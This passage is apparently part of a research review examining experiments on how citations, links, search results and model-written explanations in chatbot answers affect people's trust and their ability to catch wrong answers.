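A citation is a tool for monitoring, so it isn't obvious how it should affect this kind of trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes an argument by Ferrario and Loi that explanations of an AI system's output cannot directly add to trust, because they are a form of monitoring. Ding and colleagues predicted that being able to check an answer would raise trust in it, but that people who actually checked would trust it less.

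Baier's account does not fit chatbots perfectly. She distinguishes trust, which depends on another person's goodwill, from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Most people probably rely on a chatbot in the same way. The ratings in these experiments measure something simpler than Baier's trust, closer to how much people believe an answer.

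### No citations, one or five

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues asked 303 people from an online research panel to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. After each answer, they rated their trust from 1 to 10.

The citations were web pages from a Google search that used the finished answer as its query. For some participants, the researchers replaced these pages with random ones found for other people's questions. They called the original pages "valid", but this only meant that the search had returned them, and nobody checked whether they supported the answers.

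Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations gave significantly higher ratings than the group without them, but ratings with one citation and with five did not differ significantly. Ding and colleagues suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people.

Random citations produced less trust than valid ones. In an analysis that adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27. Trust was therefore about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none.

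Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their full results support this only weakly. They did not report a test of the 0.13-point difference. Their only direct comparison between random citations and none was limited to random citations that people had checked. Those answers had an average rating of 7.55, which was not significantly lower than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

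The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so the true margins of error are probably wider than reported. This matters most for small differences, like the one between random citations and none.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number, which displayed the page's web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. The rate would probably have been lower if only reading the source had counted as a check.

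Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one during the experiment. The figure was 58% for those with five citations per answer and 25% for those with one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over a citation number when there are five than when there is one.

As the researchers had predicted, people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. This fits Baier's idea that people monitor what they do not trust, but the experiment can't show whether doubt led people to check the citations or checking made them doubtful.

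### Valid and invalid links

Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024 with 4,927 participants who broadly resembled the US adult population. Everyone read answers that an early version of Google's AI Overviews gave to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation.

One group saw the answers without links, and another saw the same text with clickable links. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings to get a trust score.

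Links raised the score by 0.09 points. The effect was statistically significant but equal to only about 1.5% of the scale's full range, compared with about 4% for citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Links also made people slightly more willing to share an answer with a friend (0.12 points) and raised trust more among people without a college degree.

Other changes to the display had effects of a similar size. Highlighting statements that the search engine might not be able to confirm lowered trust by 0.16 points. Describing how the AI system worked, including its strengths and weaknesses, made no significant difference on average.

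To test whether link quality mattered, the researchers replaced one link in each of seven answers. Five of the new links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Each participant in the group with links saw the faulty version of three answers, chosen at random, and the original version of the other four.

Trust was 0.02 points lower for answers with a faulty link, which was not a significant difference. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invented, irrelevant or broken.

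Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that one bad link in an answer did little to reduce trust. They replaced only one link per answer and left any others in place, so the result does not show that an answer with only bad links would gain as much trust as one with good links.

The evidence on irrelevant links is especially limited because it comes from only two questions. Their estimated effect was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 0.13 points either way. That margin is larger than the effect of adding links, so irrelevant links could have cancelled that effect without this showing in the results.

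People who were shown links spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked 0.33 more times on average. We can't tell from these figures how many people opened a source, because the count included every click on the page, including the clicks needed to give ratings. The extra time was concentrated in the first three questions. The researchers found no sign that people noticed when the first answer contained a faulty link.

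### Why the experiments disagree about link quality

Ding and colleagues found that bad citations produced less trust than good ones, while Li and Aral found no significant difference. Several differences in study design might explain the conflicting results.

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral |
|---|---|---|
| Bad version | All citations came from searches for other questions | One link was broken or irrelevant |
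| Comparison | Different people, who asked their own questions | The same people, across seven set questions |
| Difference in trust from the good version | −0.27 on a 10-point scale | −0.02 on a 7-point scale, not significant |

The most obvious explanation is that Ding and colleagues made the citations much worse, though this could only affect people who moved the mouse over them, since the citations looked the same until then. Those people should find five links to pages about other people's questions more suspicious than one broken link among several good ones.

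Checking probably doesn't explain the whole difference in trust, because people checked only roughly one in ten answers. If only people who checked could tell that citations were random, trust in the answers they checked would have to fall by about 2.7 points to produce the overall difference of 0.27. In fact, checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations.

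Ding and colleagues also looked at whether finding a random citation made people trust later answers less. They found no significant change in trust after a check.

The difference may therefore be partly due to chance. The researchers compared 87 people who saw random citations with 110 others who saw valid ones, and everyone asked different questions. One group may have contained more generous raters or asked questions that ChatGPT answered better. Li and Aral's design avoids this problem because the same people rated answers with good and bad links.

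Together, the experiments suggest that citation quality has little effect on trust when people do not look at the source. The votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected fit this pattern, since users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones.

An answer's quality can affect trust more when people are told about it. Łajewska and Balog showed 21 online workers pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was based on better or more complete evidence. The workers chose which answer they trusted more, then chose again after reading truthful notes about both, such as that an answer had "no traceable origin".

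The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Some notes were about sources and others were about whether an answer covered the whole topic, so sources do not explain all of the improvement. The workers also judged each pair twice, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted them to choose. The workers often ignored sources when the question was a matter of opinion.

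A chatbot could provide such notes only if it could identify which of its answers had poor evidence. The researchers knew which answers were weaker because they had produced them deliberately. With an ordinary citation, readers have to check for themselves how good the evidence is.

### Trust before and after people learn the answer

Warren and colleagues, who also interviewed and surveyed users, ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Half the answer versions were wrong. For example, one gave the acceleration of a block as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2.

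Some people saw source icons below the answer. Others saw a label, a speech bubble or a percentage that expressed high or low confidence, or source icons with a sentence about how widely sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer. Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and then rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

The source icons and confidence labels had small effects. Answers with source icons got the highest average accuracy rating (3.79), but this was not statistically significantly higher than the 3.66 for answers with a confidence percentage. Trust was significantly higher with source icons than with a percentage. However, ratings with icons or confidence labels often did not differ from those in the control group.

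People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. In the groups that saw a statement of confidence, high confidence raised perceived accuracy about as much as being right did. It raised ratings for both right and wrong answers, so it did not help people tell them apart.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked again about trust. The differences in trust between the types of icon and label disappeared, while the difference between right and wrong answers became very large. This is unsurprising, since source icons add little once a person knows that the answer is wrong. Sources may still affect trust in everyday use, where people often never learn whether an answer was right.

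The experiment probably understates what working citations can do. Participants saw a static image, so they could not open the sources, and they did not have to act on the answer. Each person also saw only one answer, so the experiment could not test whether people would learn over time when to trust the chatbot.

### Trust in right and wrong answers

Higher trust is useful when an answer is right and harmful when it is wrong. An average across all answers can hide this difference. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and people rate their trust in both right and wrong ones at 6 out of 10. Adding citations could change the ratings in either of these ways:

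| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations raise all ratings | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Citations help people tell answers apart | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Average trust could rise by the same amount whether or not the added trust was deserved. Ding and colleagues did not grade the chatbot's answers, so their results cannot show which happened. They also found that people trusted answers less when they checked the citations, but this lower trust was appropriate only if those answers were wrong.

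One question in Li and Aral's experiment was about government policies to fight inflation, but part of the answer recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight deflation. The answer cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the cited article's title pointed to the mistake.

The inflation question was one of only three on which links significantly raised trust. Links had no significant effect on trust in another faulty answer, which misstated who should get a vaccine booster. Two faulty answers are too few to show how links generally affect trust in wrong answers, but the inflation answer shows that trust can rise even when the evidence needed to correct the error is available.

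Citations can also help people's trust better match whether a claim is correct. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that showed people the steps and results of the data analysis behind a chatbot's claims. Compared with no explanation, these citations raised the perceived accuracy of correct claims and lowered that of incorrect ones. People also rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than when they saw the computer code.

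## Experiments on error detection: whether people with sources catch wrong answers

A person can rate a wrong answer as slightly less accurate and still act on it. In 2024, Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether sources help people reject wrong answers.

They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the first square holds one grain and each square after it holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the error and gave the right answer.

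Across the study, participants gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But on four other occasions they checked sources and still agreed with a wrong answer.

### Two-choice questions with and without sources

Sixteen people are too few to measure an effect, so Kim and colleagues followed up with a controlled experiment on 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

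Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an AI system the researchers invented. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one answer appeared alone, one with a paragraph of explanation, one with three links, and one with both. The researchers asked participants not to search the web and never told them whether an answer was right.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
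|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so the last column also shows the share of people who rejected Theta's wrong answers.

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, so sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

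Still, people with sources alone rejected fewer than a third of the wrong answers, while random guessing would have rejected half. This is partly due to the choice of questions. When Theta gave only an answer, 78.2% of people accepted it if it was wrong and 67.2% if it was right, so the wrong answers must have seemed more plausible.

Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the more realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources to the explanation raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 17.2% to 23.1%.

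Leaving out the explanation would help people reject wrong answers but also make them reject more right ones. If people behaved the same way however accurate the system was, showing an explanation with sources would lead to more correct decisions than showing sources alone whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Theta was right half the time, which is much worse than current chatbots.

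Sources also made people more confident in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong. Their average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 after a wrong answer without sources and 5.43 after a wrong answer with sources. Some of that extra confidence was deserved, because the average includes people who had found the error.

Sometimes people could catch an error without checking a source, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference may also be due to those questions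 being easier.

### Who clicked

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, 45 clicked at least one on all four questions that had sources, and the other 74 did so on some of them. Participants clicked a link in 318 of 1,232 cases, about a quarter.

People checked the sources no more often when an answer was wrong than when it was right. When an answer came with sources alone, they clicked on a source in 28.2% of cases if the answer was right and 27.9% if it was wrong. When it also came with an explanation, they did so in 25.0% of cases if it was right and 22.1% if it was wrong.

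Participants in the think-aloud study had checked sources much more often, in 63.8% of the cases where ChatGPT gave any. They were talking to a researcher, which probably made them more careful. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports results closer to the low rate in the larger experiment. In its user study of several chatbots, people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time for every chatbot. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT.

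### Measured values for the acceptance condition

The earlier condition for when citations reduce accepted errors used invented numbers. Kim and colleagues' results give real numbers for wrong answers, with and without an explanation combined.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| *a*: people accept the wrong answer when it has no sources | 80.5% |
| *b*: people accept it when they see sources but do not click | 75.8% |
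| *c*: people click | 25.0% |
| *d*: people who click reject the wrong answer | 37.0% |

The share of wrong answers that people accepted when they had sources was therefore

(1 − 0.25) × 0.758 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.726.

People accepted 72.6% of wrong answers with sources and 80.5% of those without, so sources reduced accepted errors by about eight percentage points. The researchers randomly chose which answers had sources, so this difference is a fair estimate of the effect of offering them.

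Here, people who saw citations but did not check them were slightly less likely to accept a wrong answer, whereas in the invented example they became more likely to. Cases without a click account for nearly half of the eight-point improvement.

This could be chance, because the difference between 80.5% and 75.8% is about as large as its margin of error. People who already knew the right answer may also have had no reason to click, which would lower the acceptance rate among people who didn't click. Theta's links appeared as full web addresses, which may have given some people a hint.

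Participants who clicked accepted 63.0% of wrong answers, compared with 75.8% for those who didn't. This gap doesn't measure the effect of clicking, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious of the answer.

Suspicion alone does not explain the gap, because it would make people reject more right answers too. But people who clicked accepted 81.7% of right answers, compared with 74.8% for those who did not. They may have learned something from the pages, or they may have been likely to do better anyway. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that randomly assigns who opens the sources.

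Even if everyone had clicked and done as well as those who did click, they would still have accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues describe the sources as real, relevant and mostly accurate, but do not report how easily a reader could find the answer in them. One of the links for the question about Brazil led to the country's page in the CIA's World Factbook. A reader would need to compare Brazil's population with the whole continent's to answer the question.

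The way the researchers found the links may also have made errors harder to catch. For each wrong answer, they asked the search engine Perplexity why the answer was correct, then used three of the sources it returned. This could have steered the search towards pages that seem to fit the error.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might disappear with worse sources. Many readers might not notice that the sources are worse, since in Li and Aral's experiment one bad link barely lowered trust.

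### Search results that people do not have to open

Participants in another experiment could see some of the evidence without clicking. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of AI answers to TruthfulQA questions, which are about common misconceptions. Each person saw three correct answers, three slightly wrong ones and three very wrong ones.

For example, one correct answer was that swallowed gum generally passes through the digestive system. The slightly wrong version added that gum often blocks the intestines. The very wrong version was that gum wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

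One group saw only the answers. Another also saw screenshots of Google's first three results for each question. A third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results. The table shows average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Answer | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
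| Very wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search results significantly lowered the ratings of wrong answers without lowering those of correct ones. The gap in ratings between correct and slightly wrong answers was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves.

Only people who ran their own search rated correct answers higher than the group without results did. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system presents evidence that confirms its own answer. A simpler possibility is that people who searched could open the pages and read more, while those shown results had only three screenshots.

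These ratings don't show how many people caught an error. Even with search results, slightly wrong answers scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, so many participants probably still thought them more accurate than inaccurate. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would accept the answers.

The evidence was also unusually good. About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, as might be expected for well-known misconceptions that many websites debunk. For the group with fixed results, the researchers had searched for the question itself, so the wrong answer did not affect which pages appeared, whereas it can when a chatbot answers first and adds citations afterwards.

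Developers may have a reason not to offer such help. Participants rated the AI system 3.55 out of 5 overall without search results, but only about 3.3 with either kind of results. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction could conclude that the feature that exposed errors made the product worse.

### When people decide for themselves whether to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let people check answers however they liked. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave a wrong answer to about half of them. The chatbot's answers included working links, and a button next to the chatbot opened a Google search. Participants could also use other websites and chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

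Most participants either opened ordinary websites on all six questions (82 people) or never opened them (63). The correctness of the chatbot's answer did not significantly affect whether they looked. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look.

When asked afterwards how they had decided what to trust, 115 participants said they had checked some answers but not others. Only 54 opened ordinary websites for some questions and not for others. People may overestimate how selectively they check, although some may have been counting checks with other AI tools.

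People who visited more websites did not get significantly more answers right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is probably in large part because Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions so that online sources would conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer from the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

One question was which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes answered Venezuela, and Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries also ranked Venezuela ahead of Colombia. A participant who found that page would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

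Participants who consulted more AI tools, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, were more accurate overall. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. The higher overall accuracy is therefore hard to attribute to the tools, since people who use several may be better at this kind of task.

In the same experiment, participants whose chatbot had a warm, enthusiastic style agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with the neutral version did. However, they were not significantly less likely to find the right answer. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

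This study is better evidence about searching than about citations, because the chatbot's own links made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Everyone could search, so there was no comparison group without search. Participants had also agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, which many people would refuse to do.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, also let people choose whether to check. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI system whose answers were wrong half the time, and could open links or search the web. Participants who saw how uncertain the system was about each step in its reasoning checked outside sources less than those who saw no such information.

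None of the ways of showing uncertainty reliably changed how many questions people got right. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard. If so, the checks people skipped might not have helped. Every group had links, so the study does not measure their effect.

### Citations that match and citations that do not

Sometimes the cited page has nothing to do with the answer. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study in Seoul, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Six people answered trivia questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each answer linked either to a page that matched it or to a real but unrelated page. Some answers also began with a warning such as "I'm not sure".

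Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with a warning and 30% of those without one. They adopted the chatbot's answer 57.8% of the time after opening a matching source and 16.1% of the time after opening an unrelated one.

The participants clearly noticed when a page was irrelevant, but that is different from noticing a wrong answer. About half the answers with unrelated links should have been right. If that was also true of the 64 cases in which people opened such a link, about 32 of those answers were right. People adopted only about ten of the 64, so they rejected at least about 22 right answers.

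The 57.8% figure is just as hard to interpret, because Sohn and colleagues do not report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. People could have accepted nearly all the right answers and few of the wrong ones, or accepted both at the same rate.

Some of the pilot's figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants adopted 55% of all answers with unrelated links, whether or not they opened the links. Since they rarely adopted these answers after opening the link, they must have adopted almost all of them when they left it unopened. The same calculation for links to matching pages implies that they adopted only about 62% of answers when they left the link unopened. Participants had no obvious way to tell the two kinds of link apart without opening them, so these results need a larger study before anyone relies on them.

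### Physicians who had to read the evidence

Experts might do better because they know the subject and can understand the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions in three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer without help.
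2. The physician saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts, together with the passages it cited. Software had highlighted the relevant sentences. The physician had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. No physician saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment cannot show how much the citations contributed. Some physicians might also have corrected themselves just by looking at the question again.

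The clearest test of error detection is the 48 cases in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The table compares these with cases in which the reverse was true.

| Situation | No passage seemed to support CORA | At least one passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |

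When a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Unlike Kim and colleagues' participants, all the physicians had evidence in front of them and had to judge it. Getting people to read sources is therefore not enough for them to catch an error that the sources appear to support.

Chanda and colleagues argue that the citations made wrong answers look well founded. That may be right, but the physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who had already begun to doubt their own answers might have been more inclined to read an ambiguous passage as supporting CORA. In that case, their judgement of the passage would partly be a result of CORA persuading them, rather than the reason they were persuaded. The numbers are also very small.

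The same table suggests that physicians had good reason to follow apparent support. When only one side was right at first and a passage seemed to support CORA, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Following it in all of those cases would still produce some serious errors.

The physicians may even have been too sceptical when they found no support for the model's answer. In 75 of these cases, either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first, and in 50 of them it was the model. By resisting the model's answers, the physicians kept 23 right answers but missed 33 chances to correct wrong ones. As with the unrelated links in Seoul, a lack of support was weak evidence that the answer was false.

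A wrong or outdated textbook could have supported CORA's wrong answers, although Chanda and colleagues state that no cited source truly could have. The researchers had hidden the passages' sources, so physicians could not take a publication's name into account.

There seems to be no comparable experiment with lawyers, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

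### Why sources help more in some experiments than in others

Only two of the experiments randomly assigned which answers or people got sources or search results, and both found that providing them helped. The experiments that found little benefit from checking therefore do not directly contradict those that found some.

| Experiment | Did people have to look at the evidence? | How well could it expose a wrong answer? | Comparison without it? |
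|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No, and they clicked in a quarter of cases | Mostly accurate pages, but the reader had to find the relevant facts | Yes |
| Nahar and colleagues | Yes, on screen or through a required search | About 91% of results contained a correct answer | Yes |
| Yazan and colleagues | No | Search results were often misleading | No |
| Sohn and colleagues | No, and they opened half the sources | Unrelated pages showed only a lack of support | No |
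| Chanda and colleagues | Yes | Some passages seemed to support wrong answers | Only the physicians' own earlier answers |

The quality of the evidence seems to matter at least as much as how often people look at it. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study often looked at websites, but many of them could mislead. The physicians read every passage they were given and still accepted some wrong answers. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study had evidence that was easy to see and usually correct, and it helped with slight errors as well as absurd ones.

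What people already know also affects whether they catch wrong answers. Kim and colleagues picked questions on which most people would guess wrong, so a source had to correct the participant's own mistaken belief as well as Theta's wrong answer. In the cases that tested whether physicians could resist CORA's errors, the physicians already knew the right answer and only had to trust their own judgement. This may be why they rejected far more wrong answers than the participants who saw Theta's.

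The instructions probably also affected the results. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of each answer, so participants knew that it might be wrong. Kim and colleagues asked participants to answer the question and paid them all the same amount, so they earned nothing extra by checking. Higher rewards reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, so people making medical or financial decisions may check more carefully than these participants did.

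*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked participants to check AI-generated answers against documents, so looking at the evidence was part of their task. They judged answers about as well with a few retrieved passages as with the full document, and they worked faster with the passages.

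## Experiments on how the evidence is shown

People can check an answer against a whole document, a few passages from it, or a model's explanation of why the answer is right. Shorter evidence saves time, but it may leave out the detail that would expose an error. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared all three. People worked fastest with explanations but missed far more wrong answers.

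### Documents, passages and explanations

Irons and colleagues had a language model read three news articles about threatened animals and extract five details from each, such as where a study took place and what it found. All 15 answers were right, so the researchers had the model write a plausible wrong version of each. For an article about capercaillie (a large grouse) in Scotland, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada.

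Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. Some participants could open the full article. Others saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer, and the rest read an explanation by the model.

| | Full document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
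| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but they hide a large difference in error detection. The last two rows follow from the two above them. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Accepted right answers count both as acceptances and as correct judgements, so they cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

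acceptance − accuracy = 0.3*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.6*w* − 0.3

For explanations, the left side is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.6, meaning that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of answers were wrong, so the results are approximate. In their own comparison, the researchers found that people detected significantly fewer errors with explanations than with either passages or the full article.

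Suppose people check a dataset of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. At these rates, checkers with explanations would leave about 18 wrong answers in the dataset and throw out one right answer. Checkers with passages would leave six wrong answers and throw out 11 right ones. The totals are similar, but the mistakes have different consequences, because someone can recheck a rejected answer, while an approved one may never be checked again.

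Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if the model made fewer errors. If only ten of the 100 answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would judge about 92% of the answers correctly with explanations and 84% with passages. But they would still miss six of the ten errors with explanations, compared with two when using passages.

Participants who read explanations were about as confident in their judgements as those who read passages or the full article. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the passages or articles. However, they trusted the AI system that produced the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.3 for people with passages and 4.1 for people with the full article.

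The best form of evidence also depended on the type of answer. For short answers, such as a location, the form of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. They also did somewhat better with the article than with passages, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

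A list of threats may draw on paragraphs from all over an article, so three paragraphs may confirm only part of the list. That could be why people who were shown passages rejected so many answers, including correct ones. This analysis was exploratory and covered only nine such answers.

The explanations were one-sided by design, because Irons and colleagues told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate" even when the answer was wrong. The model sometimes explained that the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. They had told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model had written the answers. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people mistake a defence of an answer for an independent check. Explanations from a model told to look for errors might help people more.

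The researchers also excluded articles for which a participant had opened too little of the evidence. Their results therefore measure how well people check once they open the evidence, but not how many would open it in everyday use.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

An earlier experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a more neutral instruction. The experiment used claims that people had written to fool others, half of which were true. For each claim, ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search, then judged whether the claim was true and explained why. It judged 78% of the claims correctly.

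Eighty participants, in five groups of 16, judged 20 claims each. Those who read the ten paragraphs judged 73% of claims correctly and took 2.5 minutes per claim. Those who read ChatGPT's explanation judged 74% correctly and took one minute per claim. Those who saw only the claim judged 59% correctly. As in Irons and colleagues' experiment, the overall scores for passages and explanations were close, but the results differed greatly depending on whether ChatGPT was right.

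| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Overall, the people who read its explanation did slightly worse than ChatGPT, so they would probably have scored higher by copying its verdict every time.

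The passages helped less than this comparison suggests. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with passages were right 54% of the time, barely more often than people with no help. These claims may have been harder. For almost a fifth of all claims, the search had also missed at least one sentence needed to settle the question. The passages' main advantage was that they did not steer people towards the wrong verdict.

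Showing people both the explanation and the passages did not combine the benefits of the two. These people took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but they were right about only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people per group, the difference could be chance, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made people agree more with wrong answers.

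Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim, so that people no longer saw a single recommendation. People did much better on the claims where ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong. They did worse where it was right, because they now had to choose between two persuasive arguments. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim, but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. A reader with only these two arguments could not look up which was right.

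Irons and colleagues relate their results to older research on automation. Machines that gather information often help people do a task better. When machines also recommend decisions, people tend to pay less attention and become worse at noticing failures. Retrieving passages gathers information, whereas giving an explanation in support of an answer also recommends a decision.

Another difference is that passages let people see what the source contains, while an explanation contains only what the model took from it, including any mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper reports that improving justifications on this measure required outside information suited to the subject.

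Explanations may do less harm when the source is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone could reveal two source documents by clicking boxes beside the verdict. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and the rest saw neither.

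Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The documents were in the same window as the verdict, and the participants' task was to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. This placement and task probably encouraged more checking than the outside links did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Explanations still reduced checking. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the system's verdicts. They used wrong ones 35.5%, 39.5% and 32.1% of the time. Some participants said that comparing an explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the system's reasoning. Everyone had access to the documents, so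 the experiment cannot show how much that access protected people from misleading explanations.

### Links to the exact detail

A system can take the reader straight to the detail behind each part of an answer instead of writing an explanation. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a system that does this for text based on tables. The model writes a placeholder, such as one for the visiting team's city, and software fills in the value from the table. Readers can hover over a number in the finished text to see which entry it came from.

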